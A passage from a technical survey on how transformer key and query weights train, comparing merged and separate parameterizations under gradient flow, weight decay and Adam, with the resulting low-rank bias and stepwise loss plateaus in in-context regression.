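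Some papers nevertheless cite the nuclear-norm result without its conditions. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) says that Sheen and colleagues showed that gradient flow on separate weights implicitly minimizes the nuclear norm of the weights' product. For full matrices, their proof covers only aligned initializations, on data where minimizing the Frobenius norm gives the same solution.

It seems that nobody has yet proved the general statement that, when some $W$ can separate the data and the heads have $m \ge d$, gradient flow on $K$ and $Q$ from a small random start converges in direction to a limit with the smallest nuclear norm for the tokens it selects. Even the local version, in which the weights start near a nuclear solution, appears to be unproved, although Tarzanagh and colleagues have a local theorem for the regularization path that covers the nuclear norm. A proof for narrow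 heads would also have to handle the rank limit, and a proof for finite steps would have to handle the growing smoothness bound.

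## How does weight decay act on merged and on separate weights?

The low-rank bias in the last two sections comes from training alone, and the existing proofs of it require separable data, infinitely long training or special initial weights. Most transformers are also trained with weight decay, which biases separate weights toward low rank more directly. This effect occurs at finite weights and on data that no $W$ can separate.

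### Two penalties

In plain gradient descent, decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, which has the same effect as adding $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Merged and separate training then minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(W) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|_F^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{L}(KQ^\top) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2\big).$$

By the factorization identity, the smallest weight decay penalty over all pairs $K, Q$ with $KQ^\top = W$ is $\lambda\|W\|_*$. The second problem therefore has the same minimum as $\mathcal{L}(W) + \lambda\|W\|_*$ over matrices of rank at most $m$.

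The motion of the singular values shows why this favours low rank. Write $p_i = -u_i^\top G v_i$ for the pull of the loss on the singular value $\sigma_i$. With decay, merged weights and balanced separate weights follow

$$\dot\sigma_i = p_i - \lambda\sigma_i \ \text{ (merged)}, \qquad \dot\sigma_i = 2\sigma_i\,(p_i - \lambda) \ \text{ (separate)}.$$

A merged singular value settles at $p_i/\lambda$, so any positive pull $p_i$ keeps it above zero. When the weights are trained separately, the pull has to exceed $\lambda$ to do this. If it stays below $\lambda$, the singular value decays exponentially to zero.

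Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, who brought this result to attention, solve a linear case in which the loss is $\tfrac12\|S - W\|_F^2$ for a fixed target $S$. Merged training divides every singular value of $S$ by $1+\lambda$. Separate training subtracts $\lambda$ from each and drops those smaller than $\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.3$:

| Target singular value | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
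|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Separate | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

They ran gradient descent on two $5\times5$ factors with this target, and each singular value fell linearly with $\lambda$ until it reached zero, as predicted.

Softmax attention has the same threshold. In the two-query example, with both token values at 1.5, the gradient was $-hM$ and the singular values of $M$ were 1.225 and 0.707. Separate training with decay settles where $1.225\,h = \lambda$. The pull on the second direction is then $0.58\lambda$, which is below $\lambda$, so that direction shrinks to zero. For the logistic loss and $\lambda = 0.001$, training settles at a score gap of 5.1. Without decay, the second singular value was still 3% of the first at a gap of 10. Merged training with decay keeps the second singular value at 58% of the first for every $\lambda$.

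Strong decay can also shrink separate key and query weights to zero, which makes the head attend equally to all tokens. In the three-token example with label $+1$ and logistic loss, the largest singular value of the gradient at $W = 0$ is 0.21, and small $K$ and $Q$ shrink to zero if $\lambda$ exceeds this value. A merged $W$ moves away from zero at any decay strength.

### Local minima, and how fast the penalties merge

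Gradient descent can stop at points that aren't global minima, so the local minima matter too. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that $(K, Q)$ is a local minimum of the decayed loss if and only if the weights are balanced and $KQ^\top$ is a local minimum of the nuclear-norm loss among matrices of rank at most $m$. The result requires only that the loss be differentiable, and it allows the rest of the network to train at the same time. They credit a more general version, without the limit on rank, to earlier work on matrix completion.

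The proof shows that if a small change to balanced factors lowers the decayed loss, the changed product also has a lower nuclear-norm loss, because the nuclear norm never exceeds the weight decay penalty on the factors. Conversely, if a nearby product has a lower nuclear-norm loss, splitting it evenly between two factors gives nearby weights with a lower decayed loss. Factorizing therefore adds no bad local minima, though it does add saddle points such as $K = Q = 0$ under weak decay. The theorem does not determine which local minimum training reaches.

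The nuclear norm also affects training long before the weights reach a minimum. The imbalance shrinks like $e^{-2\lambda t}$, as shown earlier, and Kobayashi and colleagues bound the gap between the two penalties by the square root of the imbalance times the size of the weights. The gap therefore closes exponentially if the weights stay bounded, which they do under gradient flow with decay whenever the loss is bounded below, as cross-entropy is.

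In the scalar case the gap is explicit:

$$\tfrac12(k^2+q^2) - |w| = \tfrac12\sqrt{c^2+4w^2} - |w|.$$

For $w = 1$, the gap falls from 4.10 at $c = 10$ to 0.12 at $c = 1$ and 0.001 at $c = 0.1$. Once $c$ is small compared with $w$, the gap shrinks with the square of the imbalance, faster than the general bound guarantees.

With weak decay, training can end before the gap closes. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their language models for about 103,000 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.001. If decay alone acted on the imbalance, that schedule would shrink it by a factor of about 80,000 at $\lambda = 0.1$, but only by a factor of about 3 at $\lambda = 0.01$.

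### Decay with Adam

AdamW applies decay separately from the gradient step, so it does not exactly minimize a penalized loss. Kobayashi and colleagues examine where it can come to rest. Adam's divisor includes a small constant $\varepsilon$, so a resting weight $w$ with gradient $g$ satisfies

$$\lambda w = -\frac{g}{|g| + \varepsilon}.$$

When $\lambda|w|$ is much smaller than 1, this gives $g \approx -\varepsilon\lambda w$, the condition for an ordinary squared penalty of strength $\varepsilon\lambda$. In a toy problem with two numbers, AdamW and Adam with that penalty stopped at the same points. Both minimized the sum of squares when they trained the numbers directly, and the sum of absolute values when each number was a product of two weights.

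With the usual $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the equivalent penalty has strength $10^{-9}$, which would hardly affect a real model. But real training doesn't come to rest, because noise from small batches keeps the typical gradient size far above $\varepsilon$. The noise level then replaces $\varepsilon$ in the calculation, which makes the effective penalty much stronger. The penalty also differs between weights with different noise levels, so it matches the nuclear norm only roughly.

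### Measured ranks

The singular values of trained weights rarely reach exactly zero, so Kobayashi and colleagues measure a "pseudo-rank", the fraction of singular values, largest first, needed to make up 95% of their sum. They vary weight decay on the attention layers and keep it fixed elsewhere.

The smallest experiment used AdamW to train a two-layer, attention-only transformer to recall which token followed a given token earlier in the sequence. Stronger decay lowered the rank of both the key-query and the value-output products. The imbalance also vanished, and it did so faster under stronger decay. Ranks were also noticeably lower with a decay of 0.1 than with no decay in a 125-million-parameter language model trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The vision transformer results include only ranks, so they don't show whether the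 lower rank helped or hurt accuracy.

They also looked for the effect in published models. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, $\tfrac12(\|K\|_F^2+\|Q\|_F^2)$ nearly equals $\|KQ^\top\|_*$ in every head, and the same is true in a pretrained vision transformer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two quantities already differ by less than 1% for two independent random matrices with equal variance and the shape of a Llama 2 head ($d = 4096$, $m = 128$). Their agreement after training is consistent with decay, but it could have been there from the start. It also doesn't imply low rank, since the two quantities are exactly equal for balanced weights of full rank.

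Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) later trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters at different decay strengths, in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. In 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, the key-query products stayed near full rank at the default decay of 0.1, and a decay of 1.0 roughly halved their rank. The value-output products stayed close to full rank even at 1.0. Weight decay therefore reduced key-query rank, as Kobayashi and colleagues had found, but the reduction at 0.1 was much smaller than in their results.

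The equivalence is also weaker in these models, because their rotary encoding leaves no single product $W$. A rotation does not change the norm of $K$, so $\tfrac12(\|K\|_F^2+\|Q\|_F^2)$ is still at least $\|KRQ^\top\|_*$ for every rotation $R$. But in general it can't equal all of these nuclear norms at once.

### A solvable model with a low-rank target

In *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025) determine whether the low-rank preference improves predictions for a model simple enough to solve. The model has one head with tied weights, $K = Q$, so the product is $KK^\top$. The inputs are sequences of $T$ random Gaussian tokens. A hidden attention layer of the same kind produces the correct outputs from a symmetric matrix $S_0$ of rank $m_0$, with noise of variance $\Delta$ added to its scores. Training minimizes the squared error plus $\lambda\|K\|_F^2$.

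In this analysis, $d$ grows while $m/d$, $m_0/d$ and $n/d^2$ stay fixed. The number of sequences $n$ has to scale with $d^2$ because a symmetric $d \times d$ matrix has about $d^2/2$ unknown entries. Each sequence of $T$ tokens gives $T(T+1)/2 - 1$ numbers that depend on these entries. There is one number for each pair of tokens, including a token paired with itself, less one because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output.

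In this limit they derive the training error, the test error and the whole spectrum of the learned matrix. Up to an overall scale, the spectrum is that of $S_0$ plus a random noise matrix, shifted down by a constant, with negative eigenvalues set to zero. The shift is the same threshold as in the linear example. With few sequences, the eigenvalues form one group. As $n$ grows, they split into an upper group for the target's directions and a lower group of leftover noise. The learned rank is the number of eigenvalues that remain positive after the shift, and limiting the head's width has no effect if the head is at least that wide.

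When the target rank $m_0$ is small, the learned rank is larger than it. With vanishing $\lambda$, the learned rank divided by $d$ grows like $(m_0/d)^{3/5}$, so making the target rank 32 times smaller makes the learned rank only 8 times smaller.

The derivation is a proof sketch, and it describes the global minimum of a nonconvex loss, which gradient training might not reach. To check this, Boncoraglio and colleagues trained the model with Adam at $d = 100$, with $T = 2$, $m_0 = 50$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, and averaged 64 runs. The test errors matched the theory for $m = 100$ and $m = 75$. At $d = 200$ the spectra also matched, including the spike of exact zeros.

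They then compared this model with direct training of a symmetric matrix $S$ under the penalty $\lambda\|S\|_F^2$. The target had rank 5 at $d = 100$, with $\Delta = 0.05$ and $T = 2$. Each method used the $\lambda$ between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-1}$ that gave it the lowest test error. The factorized model had a much lower test error across the range from roughly 1,000 to 5,000 training sequences, both in theory and in Adam runs averaged over eight instances. Direct training did worse even though it can represent every matrix that the factorized model can.

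Without noise and with vanishing $\lambda$, their formulas give the number of sequences at which the test error reaches zero. For $T = 2$ they work out as follows:

| Rank of target | Factorized | Direct | Sequences at $d = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of $d$ | $0.046\,d^2$ | $0.25\,d^2$ | 460 against 2,500 |
| 50% of $d$ | $0.211\,d^2$ | $0.25\,d^2$ | 2,110 against 2,500 |

Most of the advantage thus comes from choosing a low-rank target. The advantage shrinks from more than fivefold to about 1.2-fold between the two rows and disappears as the target approaches full rank. For targets of very low rank, the factorized model needs on the order of $d\,m_0$ sequences, while direct training still needs on the order of $d^2$.

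With tied weights, $\|K\|_F^2$ is the trace of $KK^\top$, which is its nuclear norm, so the weights need no time to become balanced. $KK^\top$ also has no negative eigenvalues, and neither does the target. The directly trained $S$ is symmetric but may have negative eigenvalues, so the comparison changes both the penalty and the set of allowed matrices. Training $S$ under a nuclear-norm penalty, once with negative eigenvalues allowed and once without, would separate the two effects. Boncoraglio and colleagues expect untied weights to behave similarly but leave that case open. Tied weights also give token $a$ the same score under query $b$ as token $b$ gets under query $a$, a symmetry that real heads need not have.

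### Removing the query matrix

A Frobenius penalty on the product can also arise in a full language model. Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, replace the query matrix of a whole layer with the identity, so each head uses its own block of the input's coordinates as the query. The head's product is then $W = KE^\top$, where $E$ is the matrix that picks out this block. The columns of $E$ are orthonormal, so $\|W\|_F = \|K\|_F$, and decay on $K$ penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of the product. This is only a partial merger, because $W$ still has rank at most $m$ and the head's scores depend only on the query coordinates in its block.

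They remove the matrix because other weights can absorb it through a change of basis. They prove this for every layer at once in transformers without normalization, if either skip connections surround only the attention layers or all layers share the same weights. For ordinary transformers, they rely on experiments.

They trained GPT-style models with 12 layers, 12 heads and $d = 768$ on about 29.5 billion tokens of web text, all with AdamW and a decay of 0.1:

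| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Peak learning rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.95M | 0.0006 | 2.944 |
| Standard, smaller feed-forward layers | 77.88M | 0.0006 | 2.955 |
| Standard, smaller $d$ | 79.73M | 0.0006 | 2.956 |
| No query matrix | 77.88M | 0.0016 | 2.944 |
| No query matrix, larger feed-forward layers | 84.95M | 0.0022 | 2.929 |

Removing the query matrix saved 8% of these parameters without raising the loss, and using the saved parameters in the feed-forward layers gave the best model. A language model of this size evidently doesn't need a nuclear-norm penalty on its key-query products. But the table doesn't show which of the two penalties is better, because the models without a query matrix used higher learning rates tuned for them, while the standard models kept the usual value. AdamW multiplies decay by the learning rate, so the same decay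 setting of 0.1 also shrank the weights up to 3.7 times as fast per step at the peak learning rate. The experiments also didn't repeat runs with several seeds.

Karbevski and Mijoski mention another complication, which affects most transformers. Decay usually skips the trainable scales in the normalization layers. If those scales grow while $K$ shrinks, the penalty can fall without changing the attention scores, so decay limits the overall size of the scores less than the formulas suggest.

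### When low rank helps and when it harms

A nuclear-norm penalty grows at the same rate with every singular value, so a direction stays nonzero only if using it lowers the data loss faster than it raises the penalty. This helps when the weak directions are noise. Suppose the matrix estimated from the data has one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.1, and only the first is real. In the linear model, a nuclear penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ removes all the noise and leaves a squared error of 0.01. The best Frobenius penalty halves every singular value and leaves an error of 0.50. If all 100 directions are real, the nuclear penalty does worse, with an error of 1.00 compared with 0.49 for the same Frobenius penalty.

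Language data seem to fall somewhere between these extremes. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the test perplexity of their language models, where lower is better, for separate decay strengths on the attention and feed-forward layers. Part of their results:

| Feed-forward decay | Attention decay 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

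A weight decay of 0.1 on the attention weights gave the best result at every feed-forward decay setting, and raising it to 0.25 made the result worse by between 0.03 and 0.12. The paper concludes that some pressure toward low rank helps but too much hurts. The harm is small, though, with standard errors mostly between 0.01 and 0.03, and changing the feed-forward decay had an effect several times larger. The attention decay also applies to the value and output weights, and it shrinks attention scores as well as ranks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of low-rank key-query products.

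The best strength also depends on whether one measures performance before or after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models on 140 tokens per parameter. Before fine-tuning, a decay of 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, 2.609, against 2.621 for 0.3 and 2.706 for 1.0. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, both models with stronger decay beat the one with 0.1, and 0.3 was best. Han and colleagues conjecture that lower-rank attention keeps a model from fitting noise in its pretraining text. But they varied decay on the whole model, and stronger decay also made its internal representations easier to separate and reduced overfitting. Testing the conjecture would require varying the decay on $K$ and $Q$ alone.

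## Why does the loss fall once with merged weights and in steps with separate ones?

Merged and separate training can also reach the same solution in different ways. Zhang and colleagues show this on a regression problem with only one best solution. The loss stays flat for a while and then drops once with merged weights, but falls in steps with separate weights, as the model learns one more direction of the data at each step.

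### Linear attention and in-context regression

In-context learning means solving a new task from examples in the input, without changing any weights. Here the task is linear regression. Each training sequence has its own hidden vector $w$ with independent standard normal entries. The sequence contains $N$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of $D$ numbers each and their outputs $y_n = w^\top x_n$. It ends with another input $z$, whose output $w^\top z$ the model has to predict. All inputs come from the same Gaussian distribution, with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$. Because $w$ changes with every sequence, memorizing it doesn't help.

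Each token stacks an input on its output, so $d = D + 1$, and the query token has a zero in the empty place. Linear attention drops the softmax and simply weights each token by its attention score divided by $N$. Head $i$ multiplies the outputs $y_n$ by a value weight $v_i$, which trains along with the key and query weights. The prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_i \frac1N\sum_n v_i\,y_n\,(x_n^\top W_i z) = b^\top P z, \qquad b = \frac1N\sum_n y_nx_n, \qquad P = \sum_i v_iW_i.$$

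This formula leaves out some entries of the weights, which Zhang and colleagues start at zero and prove stay at zero under gradient flow. Linear attention is nonlinear in its input, despite its name, because $b^\top Pz$ multiplies three data values together.

With many examples, $b$ is close to $\Lambda w$, so $P = \Lambda^{-1}$ predicts $w^\top z$ almost perfectly. With few examples, $b$ is noisy and the best $P$ is somewhat smaller. The matrix that drives training is the average of the error times $bz^\top$,

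$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top z - \hat y)\,bz^\top\big] = \Lambda^2 - AP\Lambda.$$

Here $A$ is the average square of the covariance matrix that one would estimate from the $N$ examples. It has the same eigenvectors $e_1, \dots, e_D$ as $\Lambda$. If $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$, from largest to smallest, those of $A$ are

$$a_j = \lambda_j^2\left(1 + \frac{1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda_j}{N}\right).$$

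The squared error is lowest when $F = 0$, which only one matrix $P$ achieves.

### One drop with merged weights

With merged weights, the prediction is a weighted sum of the $D^2$ products $b_jz_k$. The model is therefore a two-layer linear network that takes these cubic features as input and has one hidden unit per head. Gradient flow on it follows

$$\tau\dot v_i = \langle W_i, F\rangle, \qquad \tau\dot W_i = v_iF,$$

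where $\tau$ sets the unit of time. If any $v_i$ is nonzero, $W_i$ keeps moving until $F = 0$. Training can therefore rest at only two functions, the one that always predicts zero and the best solution. (Zhang and colleagues list only all-zero weights for the first. Weights with every $v_i = 0$ and every $\langle W_i, \Lambda^2\rangle = 0$ are stationary too, but they compute the same function.)

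Near zero, $F$ is almost exactly $\Lambda^2$. The value weight and the part of $W_i$ along $\Lambda^2$ then feed each other's growth, and both grow like $e^{\|\Lambda^2\|_F t/\tau}$. From an initial scale $u_0$, leaving zero takes about

$$\frac{\tau}{\|\Lambda^2\|_F}\,\log\frac1{u_0}.$$

For $\Lambda = I$, Zhang and colleagues solve the whole course of training. $P$ stays a multiple of the identity, and the multiple follows an S-shaped logistic curve. With $D = 4$, $N = 31$ and an initial scale of 0.01, the multiple reaches half its final value at $2.4\tau$ and takes $1.1\tau$ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. Reducing the initial scale to 0.0001 delays the halfway point to $4.7\tau$ but doesn't change how long the rise takes.

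No complete solution is known for unequal eigenvalues, but the equations show why there is no second plateau. Once the value weights have grown, every part of $W_i$ moves at a speed proportional to $v_i$, even if that part is still zero. Weak directions therefore start moving right away but take longer to finish, which gives the drop a smooth tail.

### Where separate weights can rest

Now let each head have separate key and query weights with head dimension $m = 1$, so $W_i = k_iq_i^\top$. With at least $D$ heads, this model can represent every $P$ that the merged one can. Its gradient flow is

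$$\tau\dot v_i = k_i^\top Fq_i, \qquad \tau\dot k_i = v_iFq_i, \qquad \tau\dot q_i = v_iF^\top k_i.$$

Suppose some heads have already fitted a subset $S$ of the eigenvectors as well as possible, while the other heads are at zero. The remaining error is then

$$F = \sum_{j\notin S}\lambda_j^2\,e_je_j^\top.$$

The keys and queries of the active heads lie in the span of the fitted eigenvectors, so $Fq_i = 0$ and $F^\top k_i = 0$, and these heads stop changing. The idle heads can't change either, because each of their gradients is multiplied by a weight that is zero. Training therefore stalls even though $F$ is not zero. A merged head in the same position would keep changing, at rate $v_iF/\tau$.

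Every subset of the eigenvectors, including the empty set and the full set, gives such a resting point. If the eigenvalues are distinct, there are no others, so there are $2^D$ in total, counting weights that compute the same function as one point. (If an eigenvalue repeats, there are infinitely many, since a head can fit any direction in the shared eigenspace.) All of them except the full set are saddle points, so a small push in the right direction lowers the loss. From a small random start, training learns the eigenvectors in order of their eigenvalues, largest first, so it comes near only $D + 1$ of the $2^D$ points, or five of 16 when $D = 4$.

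### How one head leaves zero

Near a saddle point, an idle head's key and query grow fastest along the strongest eigenvector that no head has fitted yet. Once they point along it, the head has only its size left to learn. Gradient flow conserves the differences between $\|k_i\|^2$, $\|q_i\|^2$ and $v_i^2$, which are all tiny at the start, so the three weights keep nearly equal sizes. Setting $k = q = ue_j$ and $v = u$ turns all three equations into one:

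$$\tau\dot u = \lambda_j^2u^2 - \lambda_ja_ju^5.$$

The head stops growing at $u^3 = \lambda_j/a_j$. While $u$ is small, the last term hardly matters, and

$$\frac1{u(t)} = \frac1{u_0} - \frac{\lambda_j^2t}{\tau}, \qquad\text{so the head leaves zero after about } \frac{\tau}{\lambda_j^2u_0}.$$

This time is proportional to $1/u_0$, where the merged model's is proportional to $\log(1/u_0)$. For eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the formulas give these lengths for the first plateau:

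| Initial scale | Merged | Separate, $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $12\tau$ | $63\tau$ |
| 0.01 | $24\tau$ | $625\tau$ |
| 0.001 | $37\tau$ | $6250\tau$ |

The difference comes from the number of trained factors that must grow together. Counting the value weight, merged weights have two and separate weights have three. Two factors of size $u$ grow at a rate proportional to $u$, which is exponential. Three grow at a rate proportional to $u^2$, which is much slower when $u$ is small. In the earlier sections, a frozen output head replaced the value weight, so merged weights had one trained factor and left zero at once, while separate weights had two and took logarithmic time to leave zero.

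Growth in proportion to $u^2$ also explains why one head grows at a time. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, call this a rich-get-richer process. Suppose two heads point the same way and start at sizes 0.0010 and 0.0009, so the larger is 11% bigger. By the formula for $1/u$, when the larger head reaches 1, the smaller has reached 0.009, and the larger is 112 times as big. Under exponential growth, it would still be 11% bigger. The larger head then finishes fitting its eigenvector, which removes that direction from $F$, and the remaining heads start fitting the next one.

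The single drop in loss with merged weights has been attributed to expressive power. One merged head can represent the best solution, so once the heads' weights have moved away from zero, further progress doesn't depend on another head growing.

The scalar equation is an approximation that Zhang and colleagues base on the early dynamics and on simulations. In their run with $D = 4$, $N = 31$, four heads and the eigenvalues above, the value weights closely followed the equation's numerical solution, and each key turned towards a new eigenvector at each drop in the loss. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) proves that heads learn one by one, but only for heads that already point along the eigenvectors at the start.

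### What the model computes on each plateau

After learning $r$ eigenvectors, the model has the loss

$$L_r = \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda) - \sum_{j\le r}\lambda_j\left(1 + \frac{1+\mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda_j}{N}\right)^{-1}.$$

For the simulated case this gives:

| Eigenvectors learned | Loss, $N = 31$ | Loss, $N \to \infty$ | Time to learn the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.0 | $6.25\,\tau/u$ |
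| 1 | 0.641 | 0.6 | $11.1\,\tau/u$ |
| 2 | 0.377 | 0.3 | $25\,\tau/u$ |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.1 | $100\,\tau/u$ |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0 | – |

In the last column, $u$ is the size of the next head when the plateau begins. In six runs from different random starts, the loss levelled off at the predicted values. Later plateaus lasted longer, as the factor $1/\lambda_j^2$ implies. Their timing also varied more between runs, because the size of the next head depends on everything that has happened to it since training began.

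With many examples, the prediction on a plateau is

$$\hat y \approx \sum_{j\le r}(w^\top e_j)(e_j^\top z).$$

Statisticians call this principal component regression. It regresses on only the $r$ directions in which the inputs vary most. On the third plateau of the simulated case, the model uses the two strongest directions. It misses the parts of $w^\top z$ that come from the other two, whose average squared size is $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. The rest of the loss of 0.377 comes from having only 31 examples. The model uses directions that it learned from all training sequences and stored in its key and query weights, whereas the textbook method computes principal components from the examples it is given.

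Once it has learned all $D$ directions, the separate model predicts

$$\hat y = b^\top\left(\Lambda + \frac{\Lambda + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)I}{N}\right)^{-1}z,$$

and so does the merged model at the end of its single drop. The margin problems of the earlier sections had many solutions among which training could choose. Here the best $P$ is unique, so the preference of separate weights for low rank can't change where training ends. It does change what one gets by stopping early. The separate model passes through solutions of rank 1, 2 and 3 on its way, while a merged model at the same loss generally uses all four directions.

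The steps also appear when the loss covers the prediction at every position of the sequence, as in language modelling. In that case, only the average of $1/N$ over the positions matters. For context lengths from 1 to 31, the formula gives a final loss of 0.38, because the short contexts contain too little information.

### Wider heads have fewer plateaus

With a larger head dimension $m$, each head has $m$ pairs of key and query columns but only one value weight $v$. Learning the first eigenvector requires $v$ to grow from almost zero, but a second pair in the same head can then use it to learn the next eigenvector. While $v$ stays constant, the second pair follows $\tau\dot k = v\lambda_j^2q$ and $\tau\dot q = v\lambda_j^2k$, so it grows exponentially.

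In the simulated case, the first head ends its growth with $v \approx 1.31$. A second pair of size 0.01 in this head would need about $39\tau$ to reach size 1 along the second eigenvector. A new head of the same size would need about $1100\tau$.

Clear plateaus therefore occur only when training has to start a new head, which is when the number of learned eigenvectors is a multiple of $m$. (The paper says that this number "divides" the head dimension, but its own results show the reverse.) Zhang and colleagues varied $m$ with $D = 8$, nine heads and eigenvalues proportional to $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots, \tfrac18$:

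| Head dimension | Eigenvectors learned at clear plateaus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 0, 4 |

At the numbers in between, the loss plateaued briefly or not at all. By the same rule, heads with $m = 8$ have a clear plateau only at the start. So when each head is wide enough to represent the whole solution, the loss curve of separate weights looks much more like the merged one. Splitting $W$ into two factors still slows the learning of each new direction, but the long steps of the $m = 1$ model also depend on its narrow heads.

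### When the steps fade

The steps are less pronounced when the starting weights are larger. Zhang and colleagues trained the separate model from initial scales between 0.02 and 0.8. Larger scales shortened all the plateaus, and at the largest the loss fell in a smooth exponential curve. The merged model's single plateau also disappeared as the scale increased. Intermediate scales gave a mixture of the stepped and exponential shapes, which Zhang and colleagues say is often seen in practice. The theory of steps describes training from small initial weights, but many real training runs start from larger ones.

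More heads shorten the plateaus too. Each head's initial size is random, so with more heads the largest sizes lie closer together and the next head is less far behind. Zhang, Saxe and Latham confirmed this in simulations. They also tried equal values for the eigenvalues that set the pace of learning, which shortened the plateaus but did not remove them. That fits the rich-get-richer explanation, since heads with different initial sizes still learn one after another when all directions are equally strong. In ordinary two-layer linear networks, equal strengths removed every plateau except the first. In the original paper's runs with eigenvalues 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, only some random starts skipped plateaus.

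Zhang and colleagues also put the softmax back, leaving the data and models otherwise unchanged. In six runs of each version, the loss again dropped abruptly once with merged weights, and it dropped several times with separate weights and $m = 1$, with much slower phases between drops. They have no theory for this case and tested it only on the small regression task.

Merged weights can also learn in stages if the outputs are vectors. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) studies a linear attention layer with a merged key-query matrix, an output matrix in place of the single value weight, and outputs $y = Mx$, where $M$ differs between tasks. Its formula for the loss has plateaus and drops, and matches the paper's simulations. The time to learn direction $j$ of the data is proportional to $\lambda_j^{-2}\log(1/\text{initial scale})$.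 With the eigenvalues above, the weakest direction takes roughly 16 times as long as the strongest.

Their result relies on tasks chosen so that every $M$ has the same eigenvectors as $\Lambda$. Each eigenvector then has its own entry in the output matrix, and that entry has to grow from near zero. If the entries of $M$ are independent standard normal numbers instead, the loss averaged over tasks depends on the output matrix only through its trace and Frobenius norm. From a small start, the output matrix then grows as a multiple of the identity, so it acts like a single value weight and the loss again falls once. Whether the loss falls in steps with merged weights therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model.

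### Softmax transformers from small initial weights

In larger models, the key and query weights may not grow until other weights have grown. Chen and Luo analyze a one-layer softmax transformer for binary classification in which all weights start at a small scale $\varepsilon$. The value matrix and two feed-forward matrices affect the loss at order $\varepsilon^3$, while the key and query weights affect it only at order $\varepsilon^5$, because their effect is multiplied by all the others. So the other three matrices grow first, and since they form a product of three factors, they take time proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ to move away from zero.

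The value matrix first goes through what Chen and Luo call condensation, in which the rows or columns that grow large line up along a single direction. Their theorem assumes, but does not derive, certain sign and alignment conditions on the weights. In a test on synthetic data, nearly all of these conditions came to hold within 200 steps. The loss fell quickly in this phase and then entered a long plateau. The key and query weights became active only then, and their rank dropped, which Chen and Luo call rank collapse. Their Wikipedia model went through the two stages in the same order. The synthetic experiment used AdamW, while the theory is about gradient flow.

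On the plateau, the key and query weights grow exponentially from a tiny size, which takes time even though $G$ is no longer small. A merged matrix would follow $\dot W = -G$ and start moving immediately, so according to the equations its plateau should be much shorter. Chen and Luo did not run that comparison.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, extend the analysis to later stages. Their one-layer softmax transformer trains its token embeddings and output weights along with separate key and query weights. The data come from a simple random process that either repeats the current token or draws a new one from a fixed distribution. One token is common and the others are equally rare. The stages are:

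1. The embeddings and output weights condense to rank one, within a time proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They form a product of only two factors, which is why the time is logarithmic here. The model then reaches a saddle point where it predicts the overall token frequencies whatever the input.
2. At this saddle point, growth is possible only in the key and query weights. They grow exponentially, and attention concentrates on the common token (the "focus" of the title).
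3. The changed attention alters the embeddings. Those of the common token and the rare tokens move in opposite directions, and the focus weakens ("dilution").
4. If the rare tokens are exactly alike, training gets stuck. Small differences in their frequencies open up a new embedding direction, and the cycle starts again.

The saddle point between the first two stages exists only because the key and query weights are separate and both zero there. With merged weights, attention would start to change as soon as the output weights gave it a gradient. The later stages also involve the embeddings, so merging might not remove every step. Chen and colleagues observed the predicted stages and cycles in synthetic data and in the text collections WikiText and TinyStories.

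### Steps depend on the optimizer

All these results are about gradient descent or its continuous limit. Muon, an optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, sets all nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update to 1, so the update has the same size in every direction where the gradient is nonzero, however weak it is. Dragutinović and colleagues analyze a simplified version, without momentum and with infinitely small steps, on the same regression task with $D$ heads of dimension $m = 1$.

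If the heads start along the eigenvectors, they all grow at the same time, each at a constant speed. With many examples, head $j$ stops at $u = \lambda_j^{-1/3}$, so it finishes after a time proportional to $\lambda_j^{-1/3}$. For eigenvalues from 0.4 to 0.1, the slowest head takes only 1.6 times as long as the fastest, compared with about 16 times as long under gradient flow for heads of equal initial size. The separate model no longer passes near the saddle points, and the steps disappear even though the key and query weights are still separate.

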